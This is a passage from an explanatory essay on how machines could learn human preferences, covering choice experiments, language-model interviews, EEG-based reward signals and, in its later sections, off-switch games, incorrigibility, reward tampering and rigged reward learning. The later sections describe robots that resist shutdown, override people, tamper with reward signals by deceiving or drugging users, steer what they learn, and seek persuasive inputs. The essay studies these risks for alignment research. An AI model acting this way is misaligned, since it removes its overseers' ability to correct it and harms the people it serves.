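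In either case, the algorithm accounts for noise with the usual exponential model of choice, with β set to 1. This model predicts that people will choose route A about 73% of the time if they compare partial returns, and route B more than 99% of the time if they compare regret. An algorithm that assumes the wrong basis for comparison will therefore draw the wrong conclusions about what people want from the game.

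All the participants learned the same scoring rules before they compared any routes. The researchers then tried to influence their answers in three ways:

| What the researchers changed | Participants in each group | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's partial return or regret on the screen | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards whichever number they displayed |
| Taught people to compare partial returns or regret | 10 | Clear shift towards whichever they taught |
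| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Small shift, statistically significant only for partial return |

Participants used the numbers on the screen without being told to. In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, one question was designed to make people consider where each route would leave them. It shifted their answers significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended.

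Answers that fitted the algorithm's assumption usually helped it learn a better reward function. But the algorithm learned less from the answers of people trained to compare partial returns than from those of untrained people, even though the trained people followed that rule closely. The groups were small in all but the first experiment.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had set people's goals themselves, so they could tell that they had changed people's answers and not their goals. Nobody has set the smoker's goals, so the smoker's answers can't be checked in the same way. The smoker may say a cigarette if the robot asks "Which would you like right now?" and no cigarette if it asks "Which would be the better decision?", and both answers can be honest. A designer who trained smokers to answer only the second question would get more consistent data, but would have decided in advance which answer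 counts as the smoker's preference.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of psychology to argue that people build their preferences partly by answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the odds are identical. Their preferences can also differ depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand.

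Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and abstract values. A question can reveal one layer but not the others. They conclude that designers should consider how a system changes people's preferences over time, as well as whether it satisfies their current ones. Armstrong keeps his hypothetical questions short to limit such changes, but in the driving game a few words were sometimes enough to change people's preferences.

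People could report their weights accurately even if they make up their preferences as they go. For example, someone choosing between homes might decide during the first few choices that size matters most, stick to that for the other 90 or so, and then report it correctly. An accurate report therefore does not show that the preference existed before the experiment, or that it will last until the person signs a lease.

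### Interviews by language models

People's answers in a long conversation depend less on the wording of any one question. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had a language model interview 1,052 Americans for around two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a model and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as the person interviewed would.

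People do not always give the same answers twice, so the researchers had participants repeat the survey two weeks later and used their consistency as the benchmark. The models predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a model at this level would get 68% right. Models given only basic facts such as age, sex and politics scored 71% on the same scale, and models given a short description written by the participant scored 70%. The interviews therefore provided a good deal of information about individuals that their demographic group did not.

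A robot could interview the smoker in the same way, and might learn about a parent who died of lung cancer or a previous attempt to quit. Interviewing also gets around people's difficulty in putting their wishes into words, which limited the agents that worked from written instructions in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. But even if a model correctly predicted that the smoker would tell the next interviewer they want to quit, the robot would still have to decide what to do about the purchases.

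### Inferring values from other values

Even a two-hour interview leaves out most of what a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest the "value generalization problem". For example, most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have been in a situation that would show it. We can still be confident that a stranger would hate it, because we know that people want to be healthy and unhurt.

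Statistics can sometimes be used to predict people's preferences. For example, a music service can predict which new band someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners. de Font-Reaulx thinks this will fail when the answer depends on someone's personal circumstances, or when nothing similar has happened before. The problem also grows as machines become more capable, because a machine that can affect more things needs information about people's preferences on more things.

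The proposed solution is to work out how one value leads to another. In simplified form, and counting the absence of x as zero, the value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + V(x) · [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and x is something else they care about. The part in brackets is how much the person believes o changes the chance of x. If o affects several things, the machine adds up the effects.

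Suppose a smoker values smoking for its own sake at 5 and serious illness at −100 (these numbers are invented). If they believe smoking raises their risk of illness by one percentage point, smoking is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to them. If it really raises the risk by 20 points, the same calculation gives 5 − 20 = −15.

An ordinary utility function would record only the 4, and inverse reinforcement learning might infer only that the smoker finds smoking rewarding. A machine with information about how the smoker arrived at the 4 could detect that it depended on a false belief, and could predict that the smoker would welcome a free lung scan if they learned the truth. de Font-Reaulx uses a similar smoker to ask whether a machine should serve the value people have or the one they would have if their beliefs were accurate, which the method leaves open.

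De Font-Reaulx supports the assumption that people's values fit together in this way by citing neuroscience research which suggests that the brain computes expected values. The assumption is plausible for choices involving scorpions but less so for complicated choices. In the experiments with homes and films, most people took shortcuts instead of weighing everything up. Someone who chooses based on one attribute may end up with something that does not suit their other goals.

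The formula can also give two answers for the same person. Many smokers know the risks of smoking. The robot could infer that such a smoker wants to quit because they love their grandchildren, and also that they want a packet of cigarettes by this evening because they dread withdrawal. To combine these inferences, the robot needs to know how much each motive matters to the smoker, but what the smoker says and what they buy imply different weights.

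### When a report conflicts with a choice

Imagine the smoker takes a version of the homes test with 100 choices between evenings that differ in company, food, cost and whether there are cigarettes. The computer fits a weight of 0.8 to cigarettes, but the smoker reports −0.3. Under the scoring method, this would count as a failure of introspection, which may be correct. But the smoker may instead have reported how much they think cigarettes ought to matter, or may have given in to temptation on most of the choices. The computer would fit the same weight in all three cases.

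Morris and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they ask people what weights they used, and choices are a reasonable guide to that. If they had asked what weights people wanted to use, they would have had no fitted number to compare with the answers. Studies of hypothetical bias have the same limitation, since they treat what people actually pay as the true value. A smoker who says a course on quitting is worth $270 and then won't pay more than $200 may have exaggerated, or may have been craving a cigarette when it was time to pay.

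The robot still needs a rule for such conflicts. If it always follows people's choices, it will buy the cigarettes, but if it always follows their words, it will also obey smokers who talk of quitting only to please their families. One compromise is to trust people's words more if their earlier reports have been accurate. This is sensible for flats and films, but someone can report their preferences about kitchens accurately and still deceive themselves about smoking. The compromise also measures accuracy by agreement with choices, so the robot would give less weight to a smoker's words each time they sincerely tried to quit and failed.

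To compare rules, researchers could give 1,000 smokers a robot that follows what they say and another 1,000 a robot that follows what they buy, then check on them five years later. Suppose the first group is healthier, while the second has enjoyed its evenings more and argued less with its robots. To decide which rule worked better, the researchers would have to judge how much health matters compared with enjoyment and being left alone. They could instead ask the smokers which robot they would rather have, but some would say the first and then choose the second.

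## Experiments that use brain signals to train machines

A machine may not need to ask people questions if it can detect their reactions to its actions in their brain activity. For more than fifteen years, researchers have used such reactions to train cursors, game-playing programs and robots, relying mostly on a signal the brain produces when a person notices a mistake. This works for tasks where everyone agrees on what a mistake is, but nobody has yet used it to teach a machine what a person values.

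### From scalp voltage to reward

Most of these experiments use electroencephalography, or EEG, in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the small voltages that brain cells produce. EEG is much cheaper than fMRI and can follow changes that last a few thousandths of a second. But it shows only roughly where the activity comes from, and it mostly reflects the brain's outer layer.

When someone notices a mistake, the voltage of their brain signal rises and dips over the next half second or so. This change is called an error-related potential. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* lists seven kinds, which differ in who makes the mistake and how the person finds out. Researchers who train machines mostly use the kind that appears when a person watches a machine they don't control make a mistake.

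The shape of the signal varies. In people watching a cursor, the voltage peaked after 200 milliseconds, dipped at 260 and peaked again at 330. In people watching a robot, it peaked at 300 and dipped at 400. A computer therefore has to learn from examples what a reaction to a mistake looks like.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) turned the signal into a reward for a program learning to find its way through a maze. The program used reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that earned more reward. It moved every 1.5 seconds while a person in an electrode cap watched. After each move, the computer extracted 0.8 seconds of EEG and filtered out very slow and very fast fluctuations.

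To interpret these recordings, the computer needed examples of right and wrong moves. Xu and colleagues took them from a simpler game, in which a cart catches falling eggs and the right move is obvious. The computer averaged the recordings after right moves and those after wrong ones, and found the combination of electrodes that best separated the two. A classifier then gave each new recording a score for how much it resembled a reaction to a mistake. In the simplest version of the method, if the score passed a threshold, the computer subtracted a penalty from the program's reward for that move. The maze itself gave a reward only at the end, for winning or losing, so the penalties gave information about wrong turns much earlier.

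### What wrong readings do

Classifiers typically interpret a single EEG reading correctly 65 to 95% of the time, according to *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*. At 75% accuracy, a machine could reduce errors by repeating the same move three times and going with the majority of the readings. The probability that all three are right is 0.75³ = 0.42, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.42, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Five readings would raise this to about 90%.

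False alarms become a larger share of the penalties as the machine improves. Suppose a program makes 100 moves, 80 of them right, and the classifier is 75% accurate on both right and wrong moves. It will flag 15 of the 20 wrong moves and 20 of the 80 right ones, so more than half of the penalties fall on right moves. Once the program gets 95 moves in 100 right, about six penalties in seven do. The program can still learn, because a wrong move is three times as likely to be penalized as a right one, but it needs many readings to detect the difference.

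Xu and colleagues dealt with this by phasing out the brain signal. In the fuller version of their method, the program's reward for each move is

r_game + 3 · exp(−n/80) · r_brain.

Here r_game is the maze's own reward, r_brain is a reward learned from the EEG, and n is the number of games played so far. The weight on the brain signal starts at 3, drops to about 1.1 after 80 games and is 0.15 after 240. By then the program can rely on whether it wins. A robot learning what the smoker wants would have no second reward to replace the brain signal.

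Taking a majority of the readings also helps only if their errors are independent. In the maze, the classifier was right 77% of the time when the program moved to a wrong square and 72% of the time when the program wrongly stayed where it was. If people barely react to some kinds of mistake, the classifier will keep missing those mistakes however often the machine repeats them.

### Robots that learn from an observer

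*Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* (Iturrate et al., 2010) describes an early experiment that recorded people's EEG while they watched a robot perform a task correctly or incorrectly. A classifier could distinguish different levels of error from single recordings, and a learning algorithm used the resulting rewards to learn new, similar tasks. The researchers wanted a reward that no programmer had to write and that could reflect each user's own judgement. According to the review of error-related potentials, they recorded error signals from people watching a real robot in a second study that year.

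In *Shared Control of a Robot Using EEG-Based Feedback Signals*, Iturrate and colleagues (2013) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the user's goal from the error signals. In a simulated grid, the method identified the square the person had in mind, and the robot reached it with no other feedback. Results with a real mobile robot were promising but preliminary. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to inferring a preference. The method depends on the normative assumption that an error signal marks a move away from what the person wants.

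Xu and colleagues similarly assume that the watcher has a private score for every move, and they use the usual exponential model of noisy choice to connect these scores to the error signals. Their participants watched about 20 sample games before the program began to learn. This method required an average of 506 readings per person, compared with 2,070 when someone watched every move during training, and the program learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without brain signals.

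The classifier also transferred between games. When trained on examples from the maze, it gave a randomly chosen wrong move in the maze a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one 89% of the time. This fell to 81% when the training examples came from the egg-catching game.

Pressing a button would be simpler than recording EEG, so Xu and colleagues had online workers label a maze program's moves by hand. They excluded the trials of workers who skipped more than half of the moves. At 1.5 seconds per move, the rest correctly labelled 74% of right moves but only 53% of wrong ones. At half a second per move, the figures fell to 56% and 22%. Averaged over twelve people, the EEG classifier correctly labelled 70% of right moves and 73% of wrong ones. The comparison is probably biased in favour of EEG, since laboratory volunteers are likely to pay more attention than online workers. Still,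 it suggests that brain signals are most useful when a machine acts too fast for people to label its moves by hand.

More recent work uses robot arms instead of games. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticise earlier systems for reducing each reading to "error" or "no error". A reading classified as an error with 95% probability would trigger the same penalty as one with 55% probability, although the second classification is barely better than a guess.

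*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses the classifier's probability as the reward instead. With this feedback, a many-jointed robot arm learned faster, took better routes and collided less often. The result held across classifiers fitted to twelve people, including some whose signals were only moderately clear. Small to moderate weights on the brain signal worked best. As in the maze, the task itself defined success, and the brain signal only helped the robot achieve it sooner.

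### A cursor that nobody meant to steer

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (2016), Zander, Krol and colleagues got people to steer a cursor without knowing it. The cursor jumped between the points of a 4 × 4 grid, with the target in one corner. Participants had to press one key if a jump was acceptable for reaching the target and another if it wasn't, but the computer ignored the keys and used their EEG to steer the cursor. Zander calls this kind of device a passive brain-computer interface, because it detects a person's mental state without requiring any effort from them.

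Nineteen people watched a cursor make 600 random jumps. From their brain responses, the classifier learned to distinguish jumps straight towards the target from jumps at least 135 degrees off course. For 16 of the participants, the cursor then became more likely to repeat a direction whenever the classifier classed their reaction as "correct". It reached the target in a median of 13 jumps, compared with 27 for a cursor moving at random and 10 for a simulated one with perfect feedback. On a larger grid that the classifier had not been trained on, the figures were 23, 90 and 14. The brain response also changed steadily with how far off course a jump went, so it contained more information than a yes or no.

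Although the participants did not intend to steer, they were deliberately judging every jump because the experimenters had asked them to rate it. The experiment therefore does not show how clear the signal would be in someone who was thinking about something else. The experimenters had also chosen the target, so the computer inferred a goal that was already in the instructions.

Zander and colleagues think the signal reflects how much each jump differed from what people expected, and they assume people expected the cursor to head for the target. But the cursor moved at random during calibration and had up to eight directions to choose from, so a jump straight at the target may have been more surprising. The classifier would steer equally well either way, because it needs only some difference between the reactions to good and bad jumps. But which jumps surprised people matters a great deal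 to anyone who wants to interpret the signal as approval.

Zander is now a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology and co-founder of the company Zander Labs. In the Foresight Institute's podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, he discusses how continuous neural feedback could improve on the human ratings that developers now use to train AI. He believes passive interfaces may offer the most concrete path to solving the alignment problem. Germany's cybersecurity agency has invested €30 million in research on these interfaces. When the cursor study came out, Zander and Krol imagined that such methods might one day transfer parts of human thinking directly to a machine, but the cursor experiment is a long way from doing that or solving the alignment problem.

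### Image generators and moral judgements

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used neural feedback with AI image generators. They hope to help people who cannot speak or type, such as some people with the nerve disease ALS, although their ten participants were healthy and had an average age of 21.5. Each participant looked at 130 images with the written prompts used to generate them, and rated each image as satisfactory or not. The best classifier predicted these ratings with 80.7% accuracy from EEG recorded just before participants pressed a key to give their rating.

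The researchers then put the classifier in a loop with the image generator. If it detects dissatisfaction, a second AI model compares the image with the prompt and rewrites the prompt, and the generator makes a new image. The EEG shows only whether the person is dissatisfied, not why, and neither AI model is retrained. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator, it rose from 3% to 28%.

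These gains may have little to do with the brain signal, because Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones. The second model could see each image and might have fixed many of the same faults without any EEG. To find out what the EEG added, the researchers would need a comparison in which the second model determined when to try again without using the EEG.

They also asked for every rating twice and dropped the images on which people changed their minds, since ambivalent people don't produce a clear error signal. That makes sense for training a classifier, but it excludes people in the smoker's position, who might well rate a packet of cigarettes satisfactory and then unsatisfactory a few seconds later.

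The post *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs* describes an attempt to improve a language model's moral judgement with fMRI. The team used scans that researchers at MIT had made about 13 years earlier, in which people read short descriptions of moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each on a four-point scale. The team trained four language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from these descriptions. They also trained the models on everyday moral questions from a data set called ETHICS, and compared them with models trained on ETHICS alone:

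| Model | Average accuracy, ETHICS only | Average accuracy, ETHICS and brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT large | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| RoBERTa large | 78.6% | 71.3% |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 64.1% | 56.6% |

Brain data helped only one model, and that gain was much smaller than the usual variation between training runs. Training on the scans also did not consistently make the models' inner workings more similar to brain activity. After 450 runs, the team calls the attempt inconclusive, which seems fair because the scanner took only one picture every two seconds and the largest model, at 884 million parameters, was very small by current standards.

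The team had hoped to show that brain scans add something to the ratings that people gave by pressing a button in the scanner, but never ran the comparison with ratings alone. Without it, even a clear improvement might have come from the ratings rather than the scans.

### Proposals for training AI on brain data

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", an extension of the method developers already use to train language models on human ratings. Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, would record people's brains while they evaluate a model's answers. Training would then favour answers with a high value of

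r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here x is the request and y is the answer. The first term, r, is the predicted human rating. B is a number derived from activity in brain regions associated with value, such as the ventral striatum, and α is its weight. The last term penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

Suppose the smoker asks whether ten cigarettes a day will do much harm. In this invented example, an honest answer gets a rating of 0.7 and a brain value of 0.1, while a soothing answer gets 0.5 and 0.6. Without the last term, the honest answer scores higher if α is 0 (0.7 to 0.5), but the soothing answer scores higher if α is 0.5 (0.80 to 0.75). The developers have to choose α, and more brain recordings would not show which result is right.

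Donoso argues that because all deliberate actions originate in the brain, recordings may contain information that never reaches behaviour, such as hesitation or effort. Some of the signals are also automatic, which Donoso thinks gives them a degree of objectivity. But cravings are automatic too, so an automatic signal isn't necessarily a good guide to what someone prefers. In the same paper, Donoso more cautiously suggests using signals of confidence to decide how much weight each rating gets. This seems more promising, because the person's stated judgement would still determine which answer is better.

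The paper is theoretical, and Donoso does not claim to have shown that the method works. Adding EEG to existing rating sessions might be cheap, but nobody knows how much data a large model would need. Donoso would start with AI models that already predict brain responses, and cites Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence that neural signals can help with alignment. That evidence is weak because of the missing comparison in their experiment.

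In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) list "reinforcement learning from internal states" among four topics for a new field of research into protecting human agency, meaning people's capacity to control their own futures. A machine would learn models of agency, not just of what people currently intend. They also ask whether enough data on behaviour, bodily measurements and neural states would let a machine predict a person's decisions to any desired accuracy, which they see as itself a threat to agency. Their simulations show how an AI's recommendations could shift people's goals, but don't test learning from neural data.

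Other AI safety researchers have suggested using brain-computer interfaces to collect training data. A model could learn to imitate a person's brain activity as well as their words, in the hope that it would think more like a human. In debate, a scheme where AI systems argue and a person judges, an interface could record more than a yes-or-no verdict. It might record that an argument scored four out of ten for approval, seven for funniness and one for disgust, which few people could report all at once. Brain data might also rule out some of the many value functions that fit a person's behaviour.

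These are all conjectures, and each would need a way to match signals to feelings, probably by asking people what they felt. It is also unclear whether an interface would do much better than a finer rating scale. The essay *WBE and DRL* suggests using brain activity as a reward for judgements that are hard to put into words, such as those about fairness. Its author thinks the approach is neglected, but suspects that a simpler method with more ordinary data would usually work as well.

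### Surprise, error and approval

Researchers have not settled what error-related potentials mean. According to the review of their use in reinforcement learning, one part of the signal seems related to a person's awareness of the mistake, and may share features with a response that the brain also makes to rare events. Engineers have mostly been able to ignore this, because in a maze the wrong move is also the one that people notice and dislike. For the smoker, these reactions can come apart:

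| What the robot does | Does the smoker expect it? | Does it look like a mistake? | Feeling at that moment | Wish on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the usual cigarettes | Yes | No | Relief | No cigarettes |
| Brings the wrong brand | No | Yes | Annoyance | No cigarettes |
| Brings nicotine gum | No | Perhaps | Annoyance | Gum |

A robot trained to avoid surprise or apparent mistakes, or to maximise approval in the moment, would learn to bring the usual brand. Only the last column favours the gum, and none of these experiments measured anything like it. The fMRI value signals used to predict people's choices might not help, since they may also reflect the craving.

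Speed is part of the difficulty, since Zander's classifier used the first 450 milliseconds of brain activity after each cursor jump. Zander and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method bypasses conscious interpretation, in which people may have to weigh competing considerations before they respond. Skipping that step saves time and effort when the task is to move a cursor, but it may leave out the smoker's thoughts about their health or children, which is where the wish to quit comes from.

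A considered value can become a quick reaction, though. Ten years after quitting, the same person might see cigarettes on the shopping list and immediately recognize a mistake. The robot would then get the right answer from an EEG, but by then the person could simply tell it.

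## What a machine could do with access to a person's inner states

The better a robot can read the smoker's wishes from their brain, the less reason it has to ask what they want, or to stop when they tell it to. A robot that is rewarded according to a brain measurement also has a reason to influence that measurement. Most work on these dangers is theoretical, but researchers have begun to decode some of what people silently say to themselves, and lawmakers have begun to respond.

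### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the researchers who proposed the assistance game, examines whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to them.

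A perfectly rational human approves good actions and stops bad ones, so the robot never loses by waiting. If the robot is unsure whether an action is good or bad, waiting is better than either alternative, because the robot learns which it is from the human's answer.

Suppose the robot is considering throwing away the smoker's last packet of cigarettes. In this example, with invented numbers, throwing it away is worth +1 to the smoker with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Leaving it alone is worth 0.

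| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Throws the packet away without asking | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Asks a smoker who answers wrongly 10% of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Follows a brain reading that is always right | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0 | 0.60 |
| Follows a brain reading that is right 80% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.40 |

A robot that has to ask the smoker what they want would stop asking if it had a perfect scanner, because the smoker's answer could only add mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of a person's preferences will defer to that person only if the person is perfectly rational. They give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A robot with a perfect scanner would treat the smoker in much the same way.

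Acting without asking can do harm even when the reading is perfect. The game assigns the same value to an action whether or not the human approved it, but most people care about being asked. If the smoker lost 0.2 every time the robot acted without permission, the perfect reading would be worth only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the robot would go back to asking.

The reading that is right 80% of the time is more worrying. A robot that accounted for the reading's accuracy would keep asking the smoker, and would follow the smoker's answer whenever it differed from the reading. A robot that assumed the reading was perfect would expect 0.60, override the smoker and get 0.40, which is worse than if it had no scanner. The snack experiment has already produced this kind of overconfidence, because the model's predictions carried as much confidence for the people it failed on as for the rest.

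Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend that designers represent a machine's uncertainty accurately, because too little makes the machine hard to correct and too much makes it useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, so machine learning models that ignore uncertainty are a poor basis for such a robot.

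The robot's uncertainty may not last, though. In the original game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. A brain scanner would be such a source, and a robot that expected to get one next week would have a reason to avoid being switched off today. Once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer, which AI safety researchers call the problem of fully updated deference.

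### What the robot and the person each know

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each player only part of the information. In their example, an AI helps someone delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

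| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an AI that serves a perfectly rational person can still do better by sometimes not asking.

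Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer to the human. Full access to a person's inner states would bring a robot close to that position, because the smoker could tell it nothing it did not already know.

Giving the robot a less detailed scan to make it defer more often can backfire. In some of their games, the AI defers less often when it has less information, or when the human has more. All of these games last a single round, and the AI can ask the human without penalty. If asking meant waking the smoker at night, the robot would have another reason not to ask.

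### Sure of itself and wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot has the wrong reward function. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance game. The human wants the robot to choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

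A programming error flips a sign in one case out of ten, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, both more than 1. The human can tell it to take the safe action, but the robot uses instructions only as evidence about θ, and no value of θ would change its choice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games. The human loses 50 in each of these games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

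A robot reading a brain could make the same error. If it mistook a signal of aversion in the tea drinker's brain for one of value, its reward function would have the wrong sign, and a better scanner would only make it more confident in the mistake. Carey's robot ignores the human because its reward function is wrong, and knowing θ accurately doesn't correct that.

One proposed safeguard is to have the robot follow orders for a trial period, and let it act independently only if it has predicted those orders accurately. In Carey's counterexample, the robot cannot distinguish a better action from a worse one and records both as the same action. The human always chooses the better one, so the robot predicts perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the worse one when it acts independently. Similarly, a robot that recorded both gum and cigarettes as "nicotine" could perfectly predict the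 purchases of a smoker who had switched to gum, and then buy cigarettes.

Carey also considers several ways to repair the off switch. Programmers could hard-code the robot to shut down on command, which restores a positive expected value of 0.9, but a faulty robot will avoid situations where the command works if it can. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working robot switch itself off. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves it worse off, but fails if avoiding the button benefits it even slightly, for example by letting it reuse the button's parts.

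Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when much of the rest of the program is wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two other approaches that do not rely on uncertainty about preferences. Designers can try to make a machine indifferent to shutdown, or have it plan as if shutdown will never happen. An accurate brain scanner would not remove either safeguard, so they seem better suited than uncertainty alone to a robot that can infer its owner's preferences well.

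### Changing the measurement or the brain

A machine that earns reward from a measurement can also increase its reward by tampering with how that reward is determined. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also describes feedback tampering, in which a machine influences the people who train its reward model.

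A robot trained on brain signals, as in the EEG experiments, could edit the program that turns voltages into rewards, interfere with an electrode, or change what the smoker feels. Engineers could check the program and the electrode, but those checks would not reveal that the robot had drugged or deceived the smoker. The positive signal would still be an accurate reading of the smoker's brain, and the deceived but contented people Bernheim describes would score highly for the same reason.

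Machines may also avoid correction. In an example from *Causal Machine Learning*, an agent should collect diamonds, but its program mistakenly rewards it for rocks. The user corrects the program when the agent passes a certain square, so an agent that only maximised its current reward would have a reason to avoid that square. Everitt and colleagues set out design principles that remove the incentive to tamper with the reward process in either of the two ways they study. Designers would still have to decide which changes to a person count as tampering.

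### Rigging what the robot learns

A machine can bias what it learns without tampering with anything. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whatever career the first parent they ask recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother, and so chooses a goal while appearing to learn one.

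The smoker's robot could do the same by choosing when to scan. Suppose a scan before the first cigarette of the day shows a strong wish to smoke, and a scan an hour later shows a wish to quit. Both readings would be accurate, but a robot rewarded for satisfying whichever wish it found would scan early, because buying a packet is easy while helping someone quit takes months.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the machine's actions can change which reward function it expects to learn on average. A stronger safeguard than preventing rigging is to make the process uninfluenceable, so that the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the machine can discover but not change.

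A hypothetical chess-playing agent shows why the weaker safeguard is not enough. A coin toss decides its colour, and it earns reward for a white win if it plays white and for a black win if it plays black. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards but not the colours. Each reward has a 50% chance either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because it then earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

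They also trained agents on a small grid. Money was worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and every move subtracted 0.1 from the reward. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, or stayed half committed to each career if it asked neither. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this agent with one that always pursued the career the mother would name.

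| Parents' answers | Standard agent's best plan | Reward by its own count | Reward by the correct goal | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes moves on a question whose answer it can already predict, because only a spoken answer commits it to the easier goal. In the second row, it predicts an unfavorable answer, so it doesn't ask. A robot might likewise skip the scan if it expected to find that the smoker wanted help quitting.

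Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the goal on what would have happened without the machine's influence. They imagine an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If someone is going to write the reward in an hour, the agent can write its own instead. But if the instruction refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by forging a note.

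For the smoker, the robot would serve the wishes their brain would have shown if nobody had switched the robot on. This resembles Kosoy's plan to rely on the user as they were before the machine influenced them. Nobody can scan that hypothetical brain, so the robot would have to predict it, and mistakes in its model of the smoker would affect the prediction. The method could also disregard a good change. If a year of honest conversation with the robot persuaded the smoker to quit, the robot would still serve the wishes they would have had without that conversation.

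Armstrong and colleagues write that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking. But Carey's examples show why people need to be able to correct designers' mistakes after the machine starts. A safe design would somehow have to let people make corrections without giving the machine a reason to steer them.

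### Predicting what will move someone

A model that predicts the smoker's response to a packet of cigarettes may also predict their response to a photograph, a joke or a message about their grandchildren. The robot could then search for whatever input produces a target response.

Some evidence for this comes from the studies in which brain scans helped predict which smokers would quit and how whole markets would behave. A tobacco company could use such scans to choose its packaging. In the driving-game experiments, researchers also changed people's answers just by displaying different numbers. These experiments tested prediction and influence separately, and none tested a machine that reads an individual's brain to find the message most likely to change that person's mind, so they can't show how much more persuasive such a machine would be.

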